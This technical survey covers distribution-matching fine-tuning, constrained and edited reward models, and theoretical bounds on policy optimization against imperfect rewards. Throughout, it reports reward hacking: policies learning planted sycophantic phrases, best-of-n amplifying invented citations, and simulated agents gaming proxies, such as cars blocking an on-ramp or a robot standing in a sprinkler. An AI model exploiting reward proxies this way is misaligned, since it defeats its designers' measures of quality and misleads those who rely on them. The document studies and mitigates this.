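A designer who wants 50% can also make the 50% distribution the goal of training. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) shows that KL-penalized training already has a target distribution, the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β). But the designer sets that target only indirectly, through the reward and β, which the paper calls a parameter "without a clear meaning".

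Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, had already separated choosing the target from training. Of the distributions that give each feature its declared average, their target is the one closest to the reference model. To find λ, they draw a large sample of texts from the reference model and weight each text by exp(λφ), where φ is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if not. They then adjust λ until the weighted average of φ matches the declared average.

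They then train a policy to imitate the target. In the basic version of the algorithm, each text the policy writes gets credit equal to its unnormalized target probability divided by its current probability under the policy, so texts that are still too rare get more credit than texts that have become too common. The best possible policy is the target itself, so the training objective gives no incentive to push the average past 50%.

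Khalifa and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that wrote short biographies. Only 7.4% were about women. With a target of 50%, training raised the share to about 36%. In another run they set four targets at once:

| Subject of biography | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
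| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

Khalifa and colleagues asked for biographies of scientists only, half of them women, and got 74.7% scientists and 28.8% women. They write that combined runs like this one raised both features by the right amount, but their figures fall well short of the targets.

These misses are undershoots, and they have a different cause from the overshoot in the calculation. Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 directly on about 4,100 of its own texts that contained the word "amazing". When the model predicted held-out texts best, only 56% of the new texts it generated contained the word. Higher rates came with overfitting, in which the model memorizes its training texts. The target was correct, but the network could not easily reach it without moving far from the reference model.

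Standard KL-penalized training met simple constraints slightly more often in their tests, but its output was less varied. When the target was very positive text, just two sentences made up almost 80% of 10,000 samples. Korbak and colleagues later made the matching method more efficient by subtracting a constant from the credit, which reduces random variation in the updates. With small batches, the improved method reached the point where half of all texts contained "amazing" after a million samples, and the original never reached that rate.

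Korbak and colleagues also argue that reward maximization cannot express a target such as 50%, because it scores one text at a time, but this is true only without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the 0.85-point reward produces exactly 50% at β = 1. A more recent method, from *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025), relies on this. It estimates the multiplier from samples of the reference model, then uses it as an ordinary reward with the KL weight fixed at 1.

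They tested their reward method on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a nine-billion-parameter model that wrote children's stories about people in various professions. Only 18% of its stories about lawyers had a female lawyer, and the target was an equal number of men and women in each profession. Their method came slightly closer to the target than Khalifa and colleagues' method at the same distance from the reference model.

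### Rewards that shrink near the target

Smith and colleagues also propose a second method, which does without a fixed multiplier. It minimizes the squared gap between the policy's current average and the target, plus a weight times the KL divergence from the reference model. The pressure on the feature is proportional to the remaining gap, so it fades as the average approaches the target. For the feature that starts at 30% and should reach 50%, the two methods have these optima, by calculation:

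| Weight on the KL term | Share with a fixed reward of 0.85 | Share with a penalty on the squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 99.95% | 47% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 49.6% |

A smaller KL weight moves the policy past the target when the reward is fixed, but closer to the target when the objective uses the squared gap. In the story experiment, the squared-gap method left less than a third as much gender imbalance as Khalifa and colleagues' method, but its policy moved further from the reference model.

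Its success depended on which prompts the training covered. Of six professions that Smith and colleagues left out of training, four became more balanced and two became less so. Both methods also worked less well on rare features. In simulations where the task was to halve a feature's frequency, they removed 80% to 90% of the error when the feature appeared in 1 in 100 samples, but only about half when it appeared in 1 in 1,000.

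*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri et al., 2026) applies the same idea to GRPO. For each prompt, it sorts the sampled responses into categories and compares each category's share of the group with its target. In the simplest version, a response's reward is its category's target share minus the category's current share. The reward is positive for categories that are too rare, negative for those that are too common, and zero at the target.

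The experiment used mathematics problems that a model could answer in any of five languages. After initial training, the model used the languages about equally often. When further training rewarded only correct answers, it drifted towards Chinese on one set of problems and towards Spanish on another. Adding the category rewards moved each language's share towards its declared target but somewhat reduced accuracy. When the targets were uneven, rewards based on the ratio between the target and current shares came closer to the targets than rewards based on the difference.

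A calculation suggests why ratios might work better than differences. Suppose two languages each have a target of 50%, and answers in the first are correct 10 percentage points more often. Correctness makes up 90% of the reward and the category term 10%. Ignoring the KL penalty, training settles where both languages earn the same total reward. With the simple difference, the first language ends up with a 95% share. With the logarithm of the ratio, one of the versions that Kulkarni and colleagues tested, it ends up with 71%. So even if a reward that shrinks near the target no longer overshoots by itself, a competing reward can still pull the policy away from the target.

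The method also cannot reward a category that is missing from the group. A language with a 5% share is absent from 44% of groups of 16, the size used in the mathematics experiments. The original model wrote almost all its solutions in English, so Kulkarni and colleagues first trained it to use all five languages.

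## How are such constraints built into the reward models of language models?

There may be no published reward model trained by posterior regularization in its 2010 form, with a projection onto declared averages followed by a refit. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models*, found "almost no previous work" on training reward models with prior constraints of any kind. The only relative they named was the margin in Llama 2. Researchers have mostly added a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss instead:

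−log σ(r_c − r_r) + λ · penalty

Researchers who add a penalty to reward model training choose its weight, λ, by trying several values, whereas Ganchev and colleagues calculate it from the declared limit. A penalized reward model can therefore end up anywhere between its behaviour without the penalty and the declared property, so researchers have to measure how much of the violation remains. Other methods limit the score margins, turn declared rules into training labels, or edit a reward model after training.

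### What independence from a feature means

Independence from length is a claim about versions of a reply that nobody wrote, such as a shorter one with the same content. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call this property counterfactual invariance and define it as

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

where f is the predictor and X(z) is the text as it would have been with the feature set to z. A dataset contains only one version of each text, so nobody can check the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive conditions that every invariant predictor must meet in ordinary data. The right condition depends on how the data arose:

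| How the data arose | Example | Condition on the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The label shapes the text | A film's star rating shapes its review; the feature is the film's genre | Independent of the feature among texts with the same label |
| The text shapes the label, and a hidden cause links label and feature | Readers vote on whether a review is helpful; the feature is its sentiment, and books attract both warmer reviews and more votes | Independent of the feature overall |
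| The text shapes the label, and selection links label and feature | The same votes, but the dataset keeps only some reviews, depending on sentiment and votes | Independent of the feature among texts with the same label, if the link is purely spurious |

One way to impose a condition is to penalize the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between groups of predictions. MMD is the largest difference between two distributions in the average of any function from a chosen family. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. The marginal penalty compares predictions for texts with and without the feature, and the conditional penalty does so separately for each label.

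The wrong penalty can punish correct predictions. In the training data that Veitch and colleagues built, the label matched the feature in only 30% of cases, so a perfect classifier would predict label 1 for 30% of the texts with the feature and 70% of the texts without it. The marginal penalty would penalize this 40-point gap even though every prediction is correct, whereas the conditional penalty would be zero.

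They saw this effect in experiments with BERT, a small language model that they trained as a text classifier. In one experiment, the label was a product review's score, and the feature was a meaningless mark on words such as "the". Changing the marks flipped 1.4% of predictions under the conditional penalty and at least 2.8% under the marginal penalty. The marginal penalty also made the classifier much less accurate when it was strong enough to work. In another experiment, the label was the product's category, which shapes the text, and the feature was sentiment. The marginal penalty made this classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

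Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, which must hold for each text and not only across whole distributions. Invariance can also remove useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that helps readers more, but an invariant predictor cannot use anything that enthusiasm changed.

Veitch and colleagues did not test reward models or policies. Preference data mostly fit the second row of the table, because annotators read the replies before choosing, but any filtering of the pairs can also introduce selection.

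### Equal scores across length bins

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied the MMD penalty to reward models. They sort responses into bins by length and compare the distributions of scores in every pair of bins:

−log σ(r_c − r_r) + λ · Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

The conditional version does this separately for chosen and rejected responses. For the length experiment, Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B on the Alpaca preference data, with 10, 20 or 30 bins and λ between 0.1 and 100. They then trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits the size of each update, at four KL weights from 0.003 to 0.1. They compared the resulting 60 runs with 56 runs that used an ordinary reward model, most of them with a flat length penalty. At similar lengths, policies trained on the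 penalized reward models generally beat the starting model more often than those trained on the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues show this as curves through the runs and give no single figure for the gain.

In the sycophancy experiment, "Yes, you are right." was added to the chosen response in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected response in the rest. After policy training with the ordinary reward model, all 50 responses sampled per prompt contained the phrase for 93% of test prompts. That share fell to 63% with the marginal penalty and 20% with the conditional penalty.

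The theory of Veitch and colleagues predicts that order. The experimenters knew which response was chosen before they added the phrase, so the label influenced the text. Four in five responses with the phrase were chosen, so a perfect reward model would score responses with the phrase higher on average, and the marginal penalty discourages that difference.

The theory does not explain all the results. Wang and colleagues tested the penalties on film reviews, where they had deliberately linked positive reviews to a topic such as music. Policies trained with the marginal penalty classified about 88% of reviews correctly, compared with about 74% with the ordinary reward model and about 60% with the conditional penalty. On shoe reviews prepared in the same way, the conditional penalty did best.

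### Separate scores for quality and length

Before the MMD method, researchers mostly penalized correlation. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two output layers, one for a quality score q and one for a length score ℓ. The sum of the two has to explain the annotators' choices, and only q goes on to train the policy. With all the weights set to 1, the loss is

−log σ((q_c + ℓ_c) − (q_r + ℓ_r)) + |corr(q, length)| − corr(ℓ, length) + |w_q · w_ℓ|

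The correlation terms, computed separately for chosen and rejected responses, push the influence of length out of q and into ℓ. The last term keeps the weights of the two output layers, w_q and w_ℓ, at right angles, so that the two scores depend on different directions in the network's representation.

Chen and colleagues trained this model from Vicuna-7B on 22,065 comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. Kendall's rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. They also trained policies with PPO and the simpler method ReMax, and GPT-4 judged the responses against those of the starting model. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best policies trained on q beat the best trained on an ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary runs included tuned length penalties and reward caps. Eight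 students who compared policies of similar length also preferred those trained on q.

Despite the near-zero correlation, the reward model q still tended to give the higher score to the longer of two replies to the same prompt. It ranked 82.4% of pairs correctly when the chosen reply was longer, but only 45.4% when it was shorter. Since 66% of the chosen replies were longer, q must have scored the longer reply higher in about 73% of pairs. The same calculation gives 78% for the ordinary reward model.

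The two results can coexist because the correlation pools replies to different prompts. Suppose the replies to one prompt have 100 and 200 tokens and score 1 and 2, while the replies to another have 300 and 400 tokens and score 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation between score and length over all four replies is zero, yet the longer reply to each prompt scores one point higher. Bradley-Terry training allows this because adding a constant to the score of every reply to a prompt does not change the loss. Such constants also don't favor any reply to a prompt over another, so a policy responds only to the one-point difference. Whether this happened in Chen and colleagues' model is uncertain, but their penalty does not prevent it, and neither does comparing length bins that mix prompts.

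### Dependence that correlation misses

Correlation can also miss a dependence on length. If replies of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, the score depends entirely on length, but its correlation with length is zero. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) criticize correlation penalties for this in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. They also criticize MMD penalties, which they think can force different kinds of responses to have the same scores. If longer answers in a dataset are better on average, equalizing scores across length bins does remove a real difference in quality.

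Their method, published in December 2025, penalizes mutual information, which is zero only when two quantities are completely independent. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so they use an upper bound. A small classifier q reads the difference between the network's internal representations of the two replies, H, and predicts a label b, such as whether the chosen reply is the longer one. The penalty is

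average over pairs i of [log q(b_i | H_i) − average over pairs j of log q(b_j | H_i)]

This measures how much more probability the classifier assigns to a pair's true label than to a label drawn from a random pair in the batch. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model to make the classifier do worse. The bound is only as good as the classifier. The length version loses part of the generality that motivated it, because b records which reply is longer but not by how much.

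Li and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs. On the reward-model benchmark RM-Bench, the ordinary model's scores had a correlation of 0.533 with reply length. The penalty reduced this only to 0.468, though that was the lowest among the methods they compared. Part of the remaining correlation may be legitimate. The ordinary model's preference for length is still odd, because the chosen replies in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones.

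The penalty worked much better on planted biases. Li and colleagues added pairs in which the chosen reply differed from the rejected one only in its bold type or list formatting. These made up about 2% of the training data, yet the ordinary reward model came to prefer the bold version 89% of the time and the list version 92.5%. With the penalty, both figures were close to 50%, though this test involved no policy. Planted formatting carries no information about quality, which makes it easier to separate from quality than length is.

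For length, they did train policies with PPO. The policy trained on their reward model averaged 66.2% over nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, up from 62.8% before training, but more than three-quarters of that gain came from a single trivia test. On a separate chat benchmark, the policy's answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the starting model. Adding the penalty to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, also helped, raising the policy's win rate against the starting model from 44% to 49%.

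The length penalty worked slightly less well when combined with a penalty for flattery. On data with planted flattery, it reduced the correlation with length from 0.481 to 0.424 on its own, but only to 0.445 when both penalties were used.

### Limits on score margins

Zhou and colleagues had constrained something else in 2024, namely how far apart two scores may be. The Bradley-Terry loss always rewards a wider margin, even between two nearly identical replies. They therefore added a term that resists margins near or above a limit Δ*:

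−log σ(Δ) − log σ(Δ* − Δ)

Here Δ is the chosen reply's lead. The loss for a single pair is lowest at Δ = Δ*/2, where the two terms pull equally hard. The limit is larger for less similar replies:

Δ* = β₁ / (similarity + β₂) + β₃

One version measures similarity as the length of the shorter reply divided by that of the longer one. Another compares BERT's representations of the two replies. With the settings used for the length version (10, 0.001 and −5), the loss favours a lead of about 2.5 points when the replies are equally long, and about 7.5 points when one is twice as long.

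This constraint uses length to limit the difference between two replies' scores, but it does not determine which reply scores higher, so the reward model can still favor replies for their length. It allows the largest score differences between replies whose lengths differ most. Even so, it could restrain a policy, because smaller score differences have the same effect on the optimal policy as a larger KL weight β.

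Zhou and colleagues trained policies with PPO on dialogue and summarization, and GPT-4 compared the results with reference answers:

| Limit on the margin | Dialogue win rate | Summarization win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 70.5% |
| Same for every pair | 60.7% | 52.2% |
| Random | 59.8% | 50.5% |
| From length ratio | 62.3% | 71.9% |
| From BERT similarity | 62.6% | 72.5% |

The dialogue test had 805 instructions, so chance could move a win rate by a point or two, and the gains over no limit are hardly larger than that. The failure of fixed and random limits on summarization is much clearer and shows that a badly chosen limit can seriously harm results. The dialogue reward models were also weak, agreeing with held-out preferences only 54% to 57% of the time. Adding the BERT-based limit to DPO raised its dialogue win rate from 61.0% to 63.9%.

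### Declared rules as noisy labels

*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the older work with unlabelled text. It uses simple rules that each pick the better of two replies or abstain. Among other things, the rules favour replies that are longer, are harder to read, have a more positive tone or contain more numbers. A statistical model called Snorkel estimates how reliable each rule is and combines the rules' votes into a probability for each pair. The most confident predictions become labels for pairs that no human has judged, and the reward model trains on these together with a small set of real labels.

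The rules predicted human preferences poorly. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the length rule matched annotators' choices 52% of the time, and the combined votes 53%. On a version of the UltraFeedback dataset labelled by GPT-4, the combined votes reached 66%. Snorkel wrongly ranked "What year?" above "1867" as an answer to when Nebraska joined the union.

The extra labels helped mainly when real labels were scarce. With 14,472 labelled pairs from the Anthropic data, they did not help. With 2,895, they raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 53.8% to 54.7%. On UltraFeedback with 2,419 labelled pairs, adding 1,890 confident labels raised F1 from 61.3% to 63.4%, but adding 21,242 lowered it to 59.3%. Hauptvogel and colleagues measured only agreement with held-out preferences and left policy training to future work.

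These rules describe what annotators tend to choose, not what makes a reply good. The length rule teaches the model to prefer longer replies, which is the habit a declared constraint on length should remove. It also applies a weak average tendency to each pair separately. With posterior regularization, the constraint could instead have been that the longer reply wins 52% of the time on average, with the model's other evidence determining which pairs those are.

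### Editing a trained reward model

A designer can also correct a reward model after training. Length calibration, proposed by Huang and colleagues (2025), models the relationship between score and length and removes it from the scores. The linear correction from Lamparth and colleagues is a simple case. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) points out that such corrections usually target a statistic pooled over prompts, and that correcting it does not necessarily help in choosing between replies to one prompt. The paper's re-test under best-of-n sampling supports this.

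Fein and colleagues, in a paper from March 2026, remove a feature from the network's internal representation instead. To find the direction for length, they collect correct answers to school mathematics problems in a concise and a verbose version. They average the final internal state h over each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then replace h with

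h − α (p · h) p

At α = 1, the new state has no component along p. The method needs no retraining and works for several features at once.

They tested five reward models and found that the sign of the length bias varied. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured verbose answers. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalized verbosity so much that they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one. A constraint that only forbids longer replies from winning would miss the newer models' error. Removing the direction narrowed both kinds of gap.

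On RewardBench2, a broader benchmark, removing the length direction reduced the DeBERTa model's rank correlation between score and length from 0.611 to 0.067. For one of the newer models, the correlation rose from 0.267 to 0.305. Fein and colleagues count this as a success because that model had been penalizing verbosity in the mathematics test. But its scores already rose with length on the broader benchmark, so a designer who wanted no correlation there would count it as a failure. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Their statistical test was designed to rule out a loss of a generous five points.

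The strength α also matters. To correct overconfidence, they removed directions associated with stated confidence and measured the correlation between the confidence level the model preferred and the correctness of its answers. For one model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For another, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1.

The method did not fully remove some biases. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise get right, the five reward models still favored the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right. The reward models' sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models seemed similarly hard to isolate. Apart from best-of-n selection, the main experiments used fixed responses and did not train a policy.

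Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, published in June 2026, edit the output layer instead of the internal state. If the score is w · h, they replace the weights w with

w − αPw

where P projects onto the directions to be removed. For a linear output layer, this is the same correction as Fein and colleagues', since multiplying the edited weights by the original state gives the same score as multiplying the original weights by the edited state. The methods differ in how they find the directions and set α.

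Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a flawed one of similar length. The flaws include invented authority, missing steps in an argument and the removal of necessary caveats. For each of eight reward models, they picked the three or four types of flaw in law and policy that it handled worst. They computed the directions from training pairs in which the model had preferred the flawed response. On the targeted types, they report an average gain of 21 points over the original models and 14 over the better of two fine-tuned versions. The smallest model went from 53% to 86%, compared with 58% after fine-tuning.

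Most of the models also improved on the hard part of RM-Bench, though not evenly. In one model, accuracy rose from 32% to 64% on chat questions but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics.

All eight models needed an α above 1, which goes beyond independence. At α = 2.5, the value chosen for one of them, the output layer's weight on the removed directions is multiplied by −1.5, so the edited model penalizes what it used to reward. Both benchmarks use pairs fixed in advance, so they don't measure how a policy would respond to the new penalty.

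## Does a constraint that holds on the training data bind the optimized policy?

A constraint on an average that holds on the audit distribution may not hold on the responses an optimized policy generates, even if no fixed multiplier overshoots its target. How much the two averages can differ depends on how much training has changed the probability of each response.

### Reweighting the reference responses

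Let f(y) be any number attached to a response y. It could be the response's length, the error in its score, or simply 1 if the response contains a certain flaw and 0 if not. Let L(y) = π(y) / π_ref(y), the factor by which training has changed the response's probability. The policy's average of f is then a weighted average over the reference policy's responses:

E_π[f] = Σ π(y) f(y) = Σ π_ref(y) L(y) f(y) = E_ref[L · f]

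Statisticians call this step a change of measure. It only works if the reference policy gives some probability to every response that the new policy writes, since L would otherwise divide by zero. L averages 1 over the reference responses, so the change in the average of f is

E_π[f] − E_ref[f] = E_ref[(L − 1) · (f − E_ref[f])]

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is never larger than the product of the two root mean squares. Therefore

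|E_π[f] − E_ref[f]| ≤ σ_f · √χ²

Here σ_f is the standard deviation of f over the reference responses, and χ² = E_ref[(L − 1)²] is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. A constraint on the reference average limits the policy's average only to within this band. The band has zero width when the policies are identical and widens quickly when a rare response becomes common, because L is squared in χ².

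### A flaw in one response out of a hundred

Suppose 1% of reference responses contain an invented citation, and the reward model scores these responses above all others. The reference responses would satisfy a declared limit of 2% on invented citations. But best-of-n returns a response with an invented citation whenever at least one of the n draws contains one, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| n | Flawed outputs | KL divergence, at most | χ² divergence, at most | Flawed outputs allowed by the χ² bound |
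|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.4 | 4.3 | 22% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.6 | 49.3 | 71% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 5.9 | 499 | no limit |

The divergences come from *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024). Mroueh proves that the standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is an upper bound, exact only under further conditions such as no tied scores, and that the χ² divergence is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The proof assumes that best-of-n selects on the score alone, so responses with the same score keep their relative frequencies.

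At n = 100, the share of outputs with the flaw has risen from 1% to 63%, with a KL divergence of at most 3.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The χ² bound allows up to 71%, close to the actual share. A KL divergence of 3.6 nats alone would allow up to 87%.

Features without rare extremes are easier to limit. Suppose the lengths of reference replies follow a bell curve with a mean of 400 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, and the reward model always scores the longer reply higher. Best-of-100 replies then average 651 tokens. The χ² bound caps that average at 1,102, but Mroueh proves a much tighter bound for features whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's. Under that bound, the average can move by at most σ√(2 · KL), which is 269 tokens here, so it can't exceed 669.

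### Small average error

The same reweighting applies to a reward model's errors. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied reward models with a small mean squared error, ε², on the reference policy's responses to a prompt. They assumed that true rewards and the model's scores both lie between 0 and some maximum of at least 1. They compared each method of choosing responses with a better policy π*, whose coverage C is the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over responses drawn from π*. C equals 1 + χ², so a large C means π* relies on responses the reference policy rarely produces.

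They prove that, for any method and any C from 16 up to the largest value the prompt allows, there is a true reward and a reward model with error ε² such that the method falls short of some policy with coverage at most C by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

With a typical error of ε = 0.1 and C = 100, the shortfall is 0.25 in the worst case, which does not describe a typical reward model. The shortfall is measured relative to a better policy, not the reference policy.

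The invented citations give an example of such a reward model. Suppose it scores 99% of responses exactly right but gives the 1% with invented citations a score of 1 when they deserve 0. Its mean squared error is only 0.01, so ε = 0.1, but 63% of best-of-100 outputs deserve a score of 0.

Huang and colleagues also found in experiments that best-of-n's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first rose with n and then fell, while the reward model's score stayed high. Their alternative penalizes the χ² divergence when choosing among the samples, and they prove that its performance does not decline as n grows.

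*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) objects to the squared error because doubling every score changes it but doesn't change which response best-of-n selects. If the error measure is instead how often the reward model and the true reward rank two responses differently, best-of-n is optimal. Even so, the paper adds its own regularizer to keep performance from declining with n. A pairwise measure doesn't remove the problem in the citation example either, since flawed responses appear in only about 2% of random pairs.

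### Errors that a KL penalty does not contain

A reward model can also have errors with no practical upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask whether a KL penalty limits the error. That depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve.

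Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean. Then for any target average proxy reward and any positive limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, some policy reaches the target and stays within the limit. Such a policy copies the reference policy almost all the time, but with a small probability c/t it produces a response that scores above t. This raises the average by roughly c or more. If p is the reference policy's probability of scoring above t, the KL divergence is about (c/t) · log(1/p). With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t increases.

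For example, suppose p = 1/t³, which gives an average reward of 1.5, and let c = 10:

| Threshold t | Reference share above t | New share above t | New average reward | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 16.5 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

With an exponential tail, p = exp(−t), the same change would cost about 10 nats at either threshold.

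The policy almost always behaves like the reference policy, so the true reward barely increases. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference level as the KL divergence goes to zero. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They assume nothing about how the error relates to quality, but they prove only that such policies exist, and training may not find them.

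They also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β falls. The reason seems to be that the factor exp((error + true reward)/β) in the formula for the optimal policy splits into one factor for the error and one for the true reward. Under independence, the true-reward factor has the same effect as it would without the error.

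Independence is a strong condition. A designer might instead require only that the error average zero at every level of quality, which is an expectation constraint, but this does not ensure that quality keeps rising with the score. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero except for responses with quality between −1 and 1, where it is random with a larger spread than quality itself. Nearly all the responses with extremely high scores are then middling ones with large positive errors. The paper gives their average quality as 0 in the limit, while a direct calculation gives 1, but in either case average quality levels off as the score rises.

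To see which case applies in practice, they measured the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly like a bell curve. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores did too, but the larger model's were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would take 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points. This is evidence against heavy tails in those two models, though no search can cover more than a tiny part of the possible sequences.

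Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw the gold score fall under optimization. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because error and quality depend on each other, as in the citation example, where the largest errors all occur on bad responses. Limiting the size of the scores would rule out heavy tails but not remove that dependence.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

A χ² penalty may be a remedy, since the χ² divergence is enormous in both rows of the table above where the KL divergence is negligible. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes it as the more pessimistic choice for cases where a KL penalty is too weak. Over the policy's responses, KL averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become, while χ² averages that factor itself. A response that has become a thousand times likelier therefore counts as about 7 in the KL average and as 1,000 in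 the χ² average.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive such a penalty from a definition of reward hacking. They call a reward a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the reference policy's behaviour. The correlation is an expectation constraint because it fixes the average product of the two rewards once both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

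Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. They prove that its gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) · (g − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

The result assumes that the policy takes only actions the reference policy sometimes takes. The resulting training objective is the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a weaker correlation r calls for a heavier penalty.

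In tasks with many steps, the penalty compares the policies' occupancies, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, instead of comparing the policies one action at a time. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has nearly the same action probabilities as the reference policy, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. For single chatbot replies, the two versions of the penalty are the same.

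They tested the method, called occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), in five environments:

- In traffic control, the proxy rewards average speed and the true reward is short commutes. Without a penalty, the controlled cars blocked a motorway on-ramp so that the motorway traffic could flow freely.
- In pandemic control, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.
- In glucose monitoring, the proxy counts the cost of treatment and the true reward measures the patient's health.
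- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where every plant looks watered.
- In a chatbot task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

Without a penalty, the true reward fell below the reference policy's in all five tasks. The occupancy penalty helped most in glucose monitoring, where the reference policy scored −72,600, the best KL penalty on single actions −73,400, and the χ² occupancy penalty −47,600. On the chatbot task, the reference policy scored 16.37, a KL penalty 16.81, and a χ² penalty 16.94. The gap between the two penalties was smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. In pandemic control, KL on occupancy did slightly better than χ². These results thus support the switch to occupancy more strongly than the switch to χ². Laidlaw and colleagues chose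 each penalty's weight using the true reward, which a designer normally cannot do.

### Optimizing for the worst reward

Many different true rewards have a correlation of r with the same proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026; a different group from the one behind *HARVE*) train the policy to maximize the lowest value it could have under any of these rewards.

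The adversary's choice has an exact solution. Let P be the proxy, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference responses, and scale the unknown reward R the same way. The constraint is E_ref[R · P] = r, so R must have the form

R = r · P + √(1 − r²) · Z

where Z also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with P. The adversary is free to choose Z. The policy's change in probabilities splits in the same way, as L − 1 = g · P + D. The first part is the shift that the proxy accounts for, and D is the rest. Since the mean square of L − 1 is χ², the mean square of D is χ² − g². A change of measure gives the policy's average reward:

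E_π[R] = E_ref[(L − 1) · R] = r · g + √(1 − r²) · E_ref[D · Z]

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality again, the last average is never below −√(χ² − g²), and it reaches that value when Z points exactly opposite to D. The worst case is therefore

r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

Liu and colleagues derive this formula using Lagrange multipliers. The worst-case reward penalizes behavior that the policy produces more often than the proxy alone would explain.

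With r = 0.6 and a proxy gain of g = 1, the worst case at a divergence of χ² = 2 is 0.6 − 0.8 · √1 = −0.2, so the policy may be worse than the reference policy. At χ² = 1.25, the worst case is 0.6 − 0.8 · √0.25 = +0.2, so the policy improves on the reference under every true reward that meets the constraint. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound gives −0.22 and +0.18 for the same two policies. The newer bound is tighter, but both change sign at χ² = g²/(1 − r²), which is about 1.56 here, so they guarantee improvement for the same policies.

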